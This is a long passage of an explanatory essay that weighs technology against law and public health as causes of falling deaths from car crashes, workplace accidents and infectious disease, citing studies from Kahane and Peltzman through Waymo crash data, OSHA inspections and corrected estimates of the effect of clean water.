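Manufacturers introduced many of these devices before any law required them. Some offered lap belts as an option from 1956, and the industry strengthened door locks in the 1960s under its own standards. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was also on sale years before it became compulsory. Kahane's total includes these early installations, so it overstates what the federal standards achieved.

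Voluntary adoption of safety devices had saved few people by the time the first federal standards took effect in 1968. Kahane estimated that all the safety devices on the road prevented about 1% of potential occupant deaths in 1967. Some devices would certainly have spread without the standards, but nobody can observe how quickly.

Air bags show how slow the adoption of a safety technology can be. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s and then dropped the option. The industry long resisted a requirement to install them, and in 1983 the Supreme Court described its campaign as "the regulatory equivalent of war". In 1991 Congress passed a law that made air bags compulsory in all new cars by the end of the decade.

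By 1984 most cars had seat belts, but most people did not wear them. State laws then made wearing them compulsory, and the number of lives saved each year by vehicle technology rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. This was the most abrupt change in Kahane's series because the belts were already installed, whereas a new device normally takes many years to spread as people replace their cars.

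### Whether safer cars make people drive worse

Kahane's estimate assumes that people drive the same way in a safer car. The economist Sam Peltzman had already disputed this in 1975, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. He argued that drivers accept some risk in exchange for arriving sooner. If belts and padded dashboards made crashes less deadly for drivers, he expected them to drive faster and kill more pedestrians, who have no such protection.

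To test this, Peltzman fitted an equation to American road death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the federal standards. The equation accounted for income, alcohol consumption, driving speed and the number of young drivers. He then used it to predict what deaths would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, so actual deaths should have been well below his prediction. But total deaths were about as high as he predicted. Fewer occupants died and more pedestrians did, and he concluded that riskier driving had cancelled almost the entire benefit. However, he did not find this shift from occupants to pedestrians when he compared states rather than years.

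Kahane's later figures give a simpler reason why Peltzman saw so little benefit. By 1972, safety technology was preventing only about 5% of potential occupant deaths, because many people still drove older cars and few wore belts. An effect that small was hard to detect in national totals, especially while a large generation of teenagers was learning to drive.

Belt laws allow a better test because states passed them in different years. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data on belt use across the United States from 1983 to 1997. People may buckle up more where driving is more dangerous, which would make belts look useless or even harmful, so Cohen and Einav focused on changes in use caused by the laws. They found that belts reduced deaths overall, but by much less than NHTSA assumed. They found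 no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others. Since Kahane relied on NHTSA's estimates, his total for belts may be too high.

Some studies support Peltzman. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) concluded that drivers in Washington State had offset the benefits of air bags and antilock brakes by driving less carefully. But complete offsetting is hard to reconcile with the long-term record. American pedestrian deaths fell from about 7,500 in 1975 to 4,109 in 2009, while cars acquired most of their modern safety equipment and seat belt use rose sharply. Under Peltzman's theory, they should have risen. People may have walked less, which would explain part of the fall.

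### Other rich countries did better

Road death rates have fallen at different speeds across the rich world, although carmakers sell much the same technology throughout it. This suggests that technology was not the main cause. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared the United States with 19 other rich countries and found that the American road death rate per person fell by 31% between 2000 and 2013, compared with an average of 56% in the others. By 2013 the American rate was the highest of the 20, at 10.3 per 100,000 people, while Sweden's was the lowest, at 2.7.

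Part of the gap comes from how much Americans drive. Per mile, the United States had only the fifth-highest death rate among the countries with data. But it ranked near the bottom for front-seat belt use, and alcohol-impaired drivers were involved in 31% of its road deaths, the second-highest share. The United States also had the technology to adopt the safety measures used in other rich countries. Most of those countries set a lower legal alcohol limit, and many use speed cameras far more widely. Sweden rebuilt many rural roads with a cable barrier down the middle to prevent head-on collisions.

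The gap in road death rates between the United States and other rich countries then widened. CDC researchers found that between 2013 and 2022, road deaths per person rose by 22.5% in the United States, while the median change in 27 other rich countries was a fall of 19.4%.

### The return of pedestrian deaths

About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, over 80% more than in 2009. This rise accounts for more than a third of the total increase in American road deaths between those years. In the CDC's later comparison, pedestrian deaths per person rose by half in the United States from 2013 to 2022 and fell by a median of about a quarter in the other countries.

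Researchers have not settled on one cause of the rise in American pedestrian deaths. Americans bought taller and heavier vehicles, and Hu and colleagues (2023), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low cars with sloping fronts. But the economist Justin Tyndall estimated that replacing the extra sport utility vehicles sold between 2000 and 2019 with ordinary cars would have prevented about 1,100 pedestrian deaths over the whole period, a small part of the rise. Most of the increase happened after dark, much of it on wide, fast city roads with few safe places to cross. Phones probably distract both drivers and pedestrians, although they are also common in other rich countries.

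Whatever the mix of causes, car buyers pay for their own protection and carmakers compete to provide it, but pedestrians have no part in that sale, so someone else has to act for them. New vehicle technology, left to the people who buy it, made occupants safer and did much less for anyone outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes that a number of other countries require new vehicles to protect pedestrians in a crash, and that Congress could consider doing the same. Crawford's view that safety is one dimension of progress fits this history only if progress includes law and road design.

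### Driverless cars

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Its own researchers produced the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police records for human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same places, and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes that injured anyone were 96% rarer for Waymo (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and no type was significantly more common.

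Waymo's crash rates are hard to compare with those of human drivers because Waymo must report even very minor incidents, while human drivers do not report roughly a third of their injury crashes to the police. Kusano and colleagues therefore adjusted the human injury figures upward. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided that adjustment in *Rise of the machines*, an independent IIHS study that is still a preprint. They read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and kept only the 22% or so that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

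Teoh and colleagues caution that about half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. They also note that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily as safe as a careful driver. The study left out freeways, where Waymo did not operate without a driver at the time, and its results may not apply to other cities or companies. Waymo was the only company that published its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the others.

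Through June 2026, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. It does not give a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough to test for a difference. According to figures from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in the same cities would have about 74 injury crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had 14, a difference far too large to be luck. Human drivers would have only about one fatal crash over the same distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about one time in three.

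Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had none over that distance, this would be strong evidence that its rate is lower, but a result of two would not meet the usual 95% confidence standard. Smaller improvements take far longer to confirm, and showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. Fatal crash rates normally include such crashes, regardless of who was at fault. Cars from two other companies, whose programmes have since shut down, did more direct harm. An Uber test vehicle with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in 2023 after another car threw her into its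 path.

Companies can correct driverless cars much faster than ordinary ones, because they can send a software update to the whole fleet. By contrast, every new American car had stability control by 2012, but only about a fifth of the cars on the road had it. However, a whole driverless fleet can also share a fault. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. All of them had the defect, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) reported that it was the company's fourth recall in 28 months.

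After Waymo's cars again entered construction zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the fault. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

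## Mines, factories and building sites: machinery and job change, or safety law

In 1913 industrial accidents killed about 23,000 Americans, or 61 of every 100,000 workers, according to CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*. In 2024 injuries at work killed 5,070, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). Taken at face value, these rates mean the risk fell by 95%.

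Machines may have reduced workplace deaths by taking over dangerous work or making it safer. Workers also moved from mines and farms to shops and offices, which lowers the national rate of workplace deaths even if no job becomes safer. The law changed too, as states made employers pay for injuries and governments began inspecting mines and factories. The effects of these changes are hard to separate, partly because a law can push an employer to buy a safer machine.

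### How good the figures are

No single series runs from 1913 to the present.

| Year | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Compiled by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1913 | 61 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1933 | 37 | National Safety Council |
| 1970 | 18.0 | National Safety Council |
| 1990 | 9.0 | National Safety Council |
| 1995 | 4.9 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2013 | 3.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
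| 2024 | 3.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The figures for 1970 to 2013 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013*, which switches in the 1990s from the Council's estimates to the Bureau's own census of deaths. Most of the apparent halving of the rate between 1990 and 1995 comes from that switch. The Council's rate for 1980 was 13.0, but CDC researchers who worked from death certificates got 7.5.

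The oldest figures are the least reliable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistics of Industrial Accidents in the United States* (1923), Frederick Hoffman, who compiled the Bureau's first national accident statistics, wrote that there were "no entirely complete" ones. The National Safety Council put deaths in 1912 at 18,000 to 21,000, somewhat below the Bureau's total for the following year. Even in 1925, employers reported only about 11,000 deaths to injury compensation authorities. *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined*, a paper from that period, guessed that 40–60% of all deaths fell outside the compensation laws, which would put the true number between 18,000 and 28,000.

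Working hours also complicate the comparison. The modern rate counts 2,000 hours a year as one full-time worker. Someone who worked 2,600 hours in 1913 would count as 1.3 workers today, so the same number of deaths would give a lower rate. Even under the unfavourable assumptions of 18,000 deaths and a 2,600-hour year, the 1913 rate would have been about 36, and the decline to 3.3 would still be 91%.

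That decline has stopped, at least for now. The American rate stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 from 2015 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026).

British workers are much safer than American workers. The Health and Safety Executive's annual report, *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026*, counts 126 deaths in the year to March 2026, against 495 in 1981. The latest rate is 0.37 per 100,000 workers, a ninth of the American rate. However, the British figure leaves out road crashes, while the American figure includes them, along with murders, suicides and drug overdoses at work. Without all transport deaths, violence and overdoses, the American total falls to about 1,990, or 1.3 per 100,000. That is still more than three times the British rate, although the two countries also differ in how many people work in dangerous industries.

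Neither country's series includes occupational disease, which kills far more people than accidents do. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year in Great Britain from lung disease and cancer, about a hundred times the number of fatal injuries. In 2024 mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people, many of whom had breathed in the fibres before the 1980s. The rest of this section covers accidents, because only their decline has a record long enough for us to explain it.

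### How to separate safer work from safer jobs

A country's injury rate is the average of its industries' injury rates, weighted by each industry's share of working hours. It can therefore fall because industries become safer or because the dangerous ones account for a smaller share of working hours. *Industry shifts in hours and nonfatal work injuries and illnesses, 2003–2008* (Measure, 2012) illustrates the difference with an imaginary economy of two industries, where rates are injuries per 100 full-time workers.

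| | Share of hours, 2004 | Rate, 2004 | Share of hours, 2005 | Rate, 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goods | 40% | 15 | 35% | 12 |
| Services | 60% | 3 | 65% | 3 |
| Whole economy | 100% | 7.80 | 100% | 6.15 |

The overall rate fell by 1.65. If hours had moved from goods to services but goods production had stayed as dangerous as it was in 2004, the overall rate would have been 0.35 × 15 + 0.65 × 3 = 7.20, a fall of 0.60. Structural change therefore explains 0.60 of the decline (36%), and safer goods production explains the other 1.05.

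The 2005 rates would work equally well for this calculation. With them, moving 5% of hours from an industry with a rate of 12 to one with a rate of 3 lowers the overall rate by only 0.45, or 27% of the decline. Both answers are valid. They differ because leaving a dangerous industry prevents fewer injuries once that industry has become safer. The two causes therefore overlap, and an analyst has to choose where to count the overlap.

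In *Deindustrialisation and the long term decline in fatal occupational injuries*, Loomis, Richardson and colleagues (2004) estimated how much the shift of jobs between industries contributed to the fall in the American workplace death rate. They collected death certificates for 67,888 people who died of unintentional injuries at work in the private sector between 1980 and 1996, and sorted them into 45 industries. The death rate fell 45%, from 5.48 to 2.99 per 100,000 workers. If each industry had kept its 1980 share of the workforce, it would have fallen 38%, to 3.41.

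Loomis and colleagues concluded that structural change explained 10–15% of the improvement. They divided the actual 1996 rate by the 1980 rate, repeated the calculation with the old job mix, and took the difference between the two ratios. By the method in the example above, structural change accounts for 0.42 of the total fall of 2.49, or about 17%. By either method, at least four-fifths of the decline happened within industries.

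The industries that lost workers were also slower to improve. Their death rate in 1980 was more than twice that of stable and growing industries, and it fell by 2.65% a year, compared with 3.43%. In the north-eastern states, the shrinking industries showed no significant improvement. One possible reason is that declining firms put off replacing old equipment and cut their safety programmes, though Loomis and colleagues did not test this.

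Newer studies cover nonfatal injuries and illnesses. Measure found that shifts between industries explained only 3–5% of the American decline from 2003 to 2008. Ruser (2014), in *Industry contributions to aggregate workplace injury and illness rate trends*, studied 307 industries from 1992 to 2008 and also found that the decline came from within industries. The twenty industries that contributed most to it included both service and goods-producing industries.

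British research has found a much larger role for job change. Spence (2022), in *What difference did Robens make?*, cites a University of Warwick study that divided workers by occupation instead of industry. Non-fatal injury rates fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003, and changes in the jobs people did would alone have cut them by about 20%, which is some 60% of the improvement.

Part of the difference comes from how finely analysts sort the workforce. Suppose a coal company mechanizes, replacing twenty pick miners with two machine operators and an electrician. Analysts who sort workers by industry would count the drop in injuries as safer mining, since all of these workers are in coal mining, while those who sort by occupation would count it as a change of jobs.

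### What machines did in coal mines

Industrial progress at first made American coal mines more dangerous. Between the early 1890s and the early 1900s, the annual death rate in bituminous (soft coal) mines rose from 2.52 to 3.53 per 1,000 workers. British mines were already safer, and their rate fell from 1.61 to 1.28 over the same years. These figures come from economic historian Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*.

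Aldrich traces the gap to the methods each country chose. British coal was deep and expensive, so mine owners wanted to extract nearly all of it. They propped up the roof with waste rock and kept the miners close together, where a supervisor could watch them. American coal was cheap and near the surface, so owners left pillars of coal to hold up the roof. The men worked alone in separate "rooms", with more blasting and little supervision. This method produced more coal per worker. Most miners were paid by the ton, so they too had a reason to keep digging when they should have stopped to prop up the roof with timber.

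Explosions attracted the most attention. On 6 December 1907, one at Monongah, West Virginia, killed at least 362 men and boys. In 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines to study the problem, but gave it no power to regulate. The Bureau's engineers deliberately blew up coal dust in an experimental mine near Pittsburgh, which helped convince sceptical owners that dust could explode without any gas. They also promoted spreading powdered rock over the coal dust so that the mixture would not ignite, using explosives and electrical equipment designed not to set off methane, and ventilating the tunnels better. Explosions killed an average of 477 coal miners a year in 1906–1910 and fewer than three a year in 1991–1995.

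Most mining deaths, however, occurred in accidents that killed only one or two people. Even in 1907, the worst year for disasters, explosions caused only 36% of deaths in bituminous mines. Falling roofs and walls have killed more American miners than anything else, followed by accidents in hauling coal, and deaths from these everyday dangers declined more slowly. In the late 1940s mine operators began replacing timber props with roof bolts, long steel rods that pin the layers of rock together. In *The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines* (2002), the mining engineer Christopher Mark found that bolts quickly became the standard support, but that the death rate from roof falls took about twenty years to drop significantly. The technology alone was not enough, because operators also had to learn how many bolts a roof needed and pay for them.

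Machines also created new dangers. A cutting machine spared the miner from hacking at the base of the seam with a pick, but its noise could drown out the cracking that warns of a roof fall. It could crush or cut its operator, its electric motor could ignite gas, and it filled the air with fine dust, which causes black lung disease. CDC reports that deaths from the other main causes in underground coal mines fell steeply over the century, but that deaths from machinery did not follow the same pattern.

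The largest gain may have come from moving workers out of underground mines. At a surface mine, workers strip away the soil and rock above the coal, so there is no roof to fall on them and gas disperses in the open air. Aldrich credits the move to surface mining with part of the improvement in safety between the world wars, when underground mines made only modest progress.

Mechanization also reduces the number of people at risk, an effect that a death rate per worker does not capture. Deaths in all American mining fell from an average of 3,329 a year in 1911–1915 to 89 in 1996–1997, while the workforce fell from about a million to 356,000. If mining had stayed as dangerous as it was before the First World War, the smaller workforce would have suffered about 1,170 deaths a year. The remaining fall, from 1,170 to 89, came from the death rate dropping to a thirteenth of its earlier level.

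Other industries show the same effect more recently. *Temporal trends in occupational injuries treated in US emergency departments, 2012–2019* cites research in which logging companies had far fewer injuries after replacing chainsaws with harvesting machines operated from a cab. It also cites a finding that more automated workplaces have fewer injuries.

### Making employers pay

Around 1900, American employers paid very little when a worker was killed on the job. The family could sue, but usually lost if the worker had known the risk or been partly at fault, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Surveys from the time found that only about half of the families recovered anything, and their average award was about half a year's pay.

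A federal law of 1908 removed much of this protection from the railways, and the cost of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. In 1910 New York became the first state to adopt workers' compensation, which gives injured workers a fixed payment without requiring them to prove fault. Forty-four states had passed such laws by 1921. Aldrich argues that the rise in costs began the long decline in accidents. Large companies put guards on machines, hired safety engineers and set up committees with their workers, and manufacturers designed safer equipment. In the steel industry, the death rate per hour worked fell by two-thirds between 1910–1913 and 1937–1939.

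In those years, electric motors also replaced the belts and shafts that had carried power across factory floors, and electric light let people see what they were doing. Workers changed jobs less often too, and new workers are the most likely to get hurt. Small companies provide better evidence on the effect of compensation laws. Their insurance premiums stayed much the same however many accidents they had, so preventing accidents saved them little money, and Aldrich reports that the laws had little effect on them.

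Economists have tested the laws' effects by comparing states. James Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery accidents fell where compensation replaced the old negligence suits. In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi used modern differences in state benefits to estimate that American job death rates would be as much as a third higher without workers' compensation. Both results support Crawford's claim that the laws gave factory owners a reason to prevent injuries.

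Coal mining is the exception. Price Fishback (1987) compared coal-producing states in the early twentieth century and found that death rates in their mines rose after the change to workers' compensation. His explanation depends on who could prevent the accident. A factory owner decides whether a saw has a guard, so he installs more guards if he has to pay for injuries. A miner working alone in an underground room decided for himself whether to stop and prop the roof, and his employer could not afford to watch him. Once he knew that his family would receive something if he died, he may have taken more chances, much as Peltzman expected of drivers with seat belts. The employer may also have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise hundreds of separate rooms.

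Fishback and Chelius studied different kinds of work, so their findings do not contradict each other. Together, the findings suggest that liability improves safety when the person who pays also controls the danger.

### Mine safety acts

In 1940 six explosions killed 276 American coal miners, and in 1941 Congress let federal inspectors enter the mines. It passed stronger acts in 1952, 1969 and 1977. The 1969 act set compulsory standards and gave inspectors much greater powers. The death rate in coal mining fell by about half between 1966–1970 and 1971–1975. After the 1977 act, deaths in other kinds of mining fell by a third.

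Such comparisons overstate the law's effect, because Congress tends to act after terrible years, when some improvement is likely anyway. To address this, Michael Lewis-Beck and John Alford examined coal mine deaths from 1932 to 1976 in *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (1980), checking whether the existing trend changed when each act took effect. They found clear improvements after the laws of 1941 and 1969, but none after the 1952 law, which was aimed at major disasters and exempted small mines. Their result is hard to explain as a return to normal after bad years, because Congress passed the 1952 act after a disaster too.

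Later work casts doubt on how much additional inspections achieve. Federal inspectors visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year, so infrequent visits would not explain a weak effect. Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth (2004) tried more than 200 versions of a statistical model relating this enforcement to injuries and kept the one most favourable to the inspectors. Even then, they concluded that the programme's costs exceeded its benefits, and that moving a quarter of its budget to measures such as heart disease screening would save more years of miners' lives. Both studies could be right, because the 1969 act may have forced mines to make the most valuable changes, so that inspectors returning to a mine that already complied found little left to improve.

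### Factory inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most other American workplaces, began work in 1971. According to the National Safety Council's figures, the national workplace death rate fell by about 1.9% a year from 1933 to 1970 and by 3.4% a year from 1970 to 1990. Britain passed a broad safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act, in 1974. According to Spence, a former chief statistician at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British rate fell by 3.5% a year in the 1960s and by 4.8% a year from 1974 to 2019/20.

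Other countries improved as quickly as Britain, so Britain's faster decline after a law is only limited evidence that the law worked. Spence found annual falls over roughly the same decades of 4.4% in France, 4.5% in Spain, 4.6% in Canada and 4.7% in Poland, which was under communist rule when its data began. These countries had very different governments and safety laws, so the falls probably had some causes in common. Better machinery and a move into services are obvious candidates. Spence still gives the British system some of the credit, especially for non-fatal injuries, which fell faster in Britain than in most of the countries he compared.

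Early studies of OSHA found little effect. Viscusi (1979) found no significant effect on injury rates from its inspections and fines between 1972 and 1975. Such effects are hard to measure mainly because inspectors go where they expect trouble, so inspected workplaces have more injuries to begin with. Robert Smith (1979) avoided this problem by comparing factories inspected early in the year with those inspected late in the same year. Inspections in 1973 seemed to reduce injuries by about 16%, but the estimate for 1974 was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

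Fines seem to reduce injuries. Wayne Gray and John Scholz (1993) found that injuries fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. But Gray and John Mendeloff (2005) found that this effect shrank from 19% in 1979–1985 to 11% in 1987–1991 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–1998.

California's safety agency chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. The study could not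 measure deaths, which are too rare in a sample of this size.

An effect of 9.4% is useful but cannot explain much of the national decline on its own, because federal and state inspectors visit only about 1% of American workplaces each year. If OSHA has made a large difference, most of it must have come at workplaces its inspectors never visited.

From 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever it proposed a fine above a set amount, typically $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened near employers just above and just below that cutoff, whose violations had been about equally serious. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

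These studies imply that weaker enforcement should lead to more injuries, and a recent change in the United States may test this. In July 2025 OSHA extended its 70% discount on fines from companies with up to ten workers to those with up to 25. Aldrich found compensation least effective at small companies, so fines may be one of their few financial reasons to prevent accidents. The latest national figures are for 2024, so they cannot show any effect. They are also hard to use as evidence for the older policy. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* linked the lower injury rates of 2024 to OSHA's campaigns in dangerous industries, but also reported that rates had not risen in any industry, which suggests a broader cause.

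### Dangerous work abroad

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them sewing clothes for foreign brands. That was more deaths than the whole American construction industry had in 2024. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and the shops on the lower floors closed, but managers with orders to fill sent the garment workers back inside.

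If rich countries moved their dangerous jobs to places like Dhaka, part of their improvement in safety would be an illusion. The UN's International Labour Organization estimates that accidents at work kill about 330,000 people a year. *Disparities in Unintentional Occupational Injury Mortality* estimated a similar total for 2016 and found that over 92% of the deaths were in low- and middle-income countries. The death rate there was 7.0 per 100,000 people, against 3.1 in rich countries.

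Moving dangerous work abroad seems to have been a minor cause of the decline. The American rate had already dropped from 61 to 18 by 1970, before manufacturing began moving overseas on a large scale. Many of the most dangerous jobs cannot move, since American construction and logging have to be done in the United States. Construction's share of the workforce grew during the period Loomis and colleagues studied. When a whole factory goes abroad, its loss counts as structural change, which explained about a sixth of the fall in deaths. A company could also move only the most dangerous stage of its production abroad, which would look like safer work within the industry, but nobody has shown that this happened on a scale large enough to matter.

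Work also became safer worldwide. *Global and regional burden of disease and injury in 2016* estimates that deaths from injury risks at work fell by 47% between 1990 and 2016, from 22.6 to 12.0 per 100,000 people. Moving jobs abroad would not explain this fall, because an equally dangerous job moved from Ohio to Bangladesh does not lower the world's death rate. The same study found that deaths from carcinogens at work fell by only 10%.

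### Dividing the credit

No study has divided the whole American decline since 1913 among its causes, but the evidence above allows a rough attempt. The rate fell from 61 to 3.3, a factor of about 18. The effects of the separate causes multiply, as they did in Kahane's figures for cars.

| Explanation | Reduces the death rate by a factor of | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement between industries | 2.5 | The pace Loomis and colleagues found for 1980–1996, extended to 1913–2024 |
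| Workers' compensation | up to 1.3 | Moore and Viscusi's estimate |
| OSHA | up to 1.4 | Credits it with all of the faster decline from 1970 to 1990 |
| Everything else | about 4 | What remains |

Movement of workers between industries accounts for about three-tenths of the proportional decline, and workers' compensation and OSHA for about a tenth each. Machinery, better engineering, mine safety acts, steadier workforces, unions and medical care together account for the remaining half. Medical care probably played a limited part, since more than two-thirds of workers who die of injuries die before they reach a hospital.

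These shares could be off by a lot. The movement out of farming and mining may have been faster before 1980 than after. Sorting workers by occupation, as the Warwick researchers did, would raise the share attributed to job change and lower the rest. The figure for OSHA is a high estimate, because other rich countries improved quickly without OSHA.

The law also contributed to the largest share of the improvement, by speeding up the adoption of some machinery. On nineteenth-century American railways, brakemen stepped between moving freight cars to couple them together and were often crushed. An automatic coupler was available by the late 1880s, and railways began to install it because it saved labour as well as lives. In 1889–1890 a new federal commission published accident statistics showing how many men the old method killed, and in 1893 Congress made automatic couplers compulsory. Coupling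 deaths among trainmen fell from 1.73 per 1,000 in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. The law was only part of the cause, since companies had already begun to buy the device, but it required railways that would have waited to install it too.

Coal may be a similar case. The 1969 act made underground mining more expensive, which gave companies a reason to dig from the surface, where fewer miners die. They also had other reasons, including demand for the low-sulphur coal near the surface in the western states. Nobody has established how many of the new surface mines they would have opened without the act.

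## Infectious disease

In 1900 infections killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans. By 1980 they killed 36, a 22-fold decline. *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States* (Armstrong, Conn and Pinner, 1999) calculates these rates from national mortality tables. The 1918 influenza pandemic interrupted the decline. After 1980 AIDS and a rise in pneumonia and influenza deaths among older people raised the rate to 63 in 1995.

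Children gained the most from the control of infectious disease. Children under five accounted for 30.4% of all American deaths in 1900 and 1.4% in 1997, according to CDC's *Control of infectious diseases* (1999). Pneumonia and influenza together killed about 200 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900. They still killed 56,511 people in 2025, or about 17 per 100,000, according to provisional data in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026).

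Worldwide, about one child in 11 died before the age of five in 1990, and about one in 27 does now. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. Nine infectious diseases caused 43% of these deaths, down from 58% in 2000. The decline in child mortality has slowed, from 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5% a year since.

Unlike car crashes and mine explosions, most infections killed people long before modern technology. Credit for their decline therefore depends on which remedies worked. The remedies have also hurt people, and doctors and researchers had to learn how to make them safer.

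### Living standards, knowledge or clean water

In the 1960s and 1970s the physician Thomas McKeown argued that medical care had played only a small part in the decline of infectious disease. He found in the death registers of England and Wales that tuberculosis had been declining for about a century before doctors had an effective drug for it. He calculated that streptomycin accounted for only about 3% of the fall in tuberculosis deaths between the mid-nineteenth century and 1971. He credited sanitation with reducing diseases spread by water and food, but much of the decline was in airborne diseases, which sanitation does not prevent, so his main explanation was better nutrition.

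McKeown's argument was influential. *'Problems of Today and Tomorrow'*, a history of British health policy, describes how a 1974 Canadian government report used it to shift attention from hospitals to prevention. But McKeown had credited nutrition mostly by ruling out other explanations. The historian Simon Szreter (1988) objected that he had underrated the work of local governments, which built sewers, regulated housing and inspected food. Nutrition does matter to some extent, since malnutrition still makes pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria deadlier for young children, as UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) notes.

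The demographer Samuel Preston (1975) plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person in the 1900s, 1930s and 1960s. The curve moved upward over time, so people in a country in the 1960s lived longer than people in an equally rich country in the 1930s. Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10–25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between those two decades. Much of the rest probably came from things a poor country could adopt without first becoming rich, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides. However, his method measured only the share of the gain that income did not explain, and could not show how much of that share came from medical knowledge.

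American cities began filtering and chlorinating their water in different years, so Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The role of public health improvements in health advances*, could compare changes in death rates between cities that had started and cities that had not. They concluded that clean water explained 43% of the fall in mortality in 13 large cities between 1900 and 1936, and 74% of the fall in infant mortality.

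Those shares have since shrunk, first because Cutler and Miller corrected their arithmetic in an *Erratum*. They had treated an effect on infant deaths of −0.46 on a logarithmic scale as a fall of 46%, but it is a fall of 37%, because e^−0.46 is 0.63. Infant mortality fell by 62% in all, so clean water's share of that fall was 37/62, or 59%.

*Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) made a larger correction. It returned to the original records and found mistakes in 79 of the 410 infant death counts. The most serious error was systematic. For nine cities in 1910–1917, Cutler and Miller had applied weights meant for death rates to the number of deaths. With the correct counts, filtration reduced infant mortality by about 12%, roughly a fifth of the total decline. A larger sample of 25 cities up to 1940 gave almost the same result, 11–12%. Filtration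 also sharply reduced typhoid, as earlier studies had found.

| Estimate | Share of the fall in all deaths | Share of the fall in infant deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutler and Miller, 2005 | 43% | 74% |
| After their erratum | 41% | 59% |
| Cutler and Miller, with corrected data | 38% | about 20% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 8–14% | about 20% |

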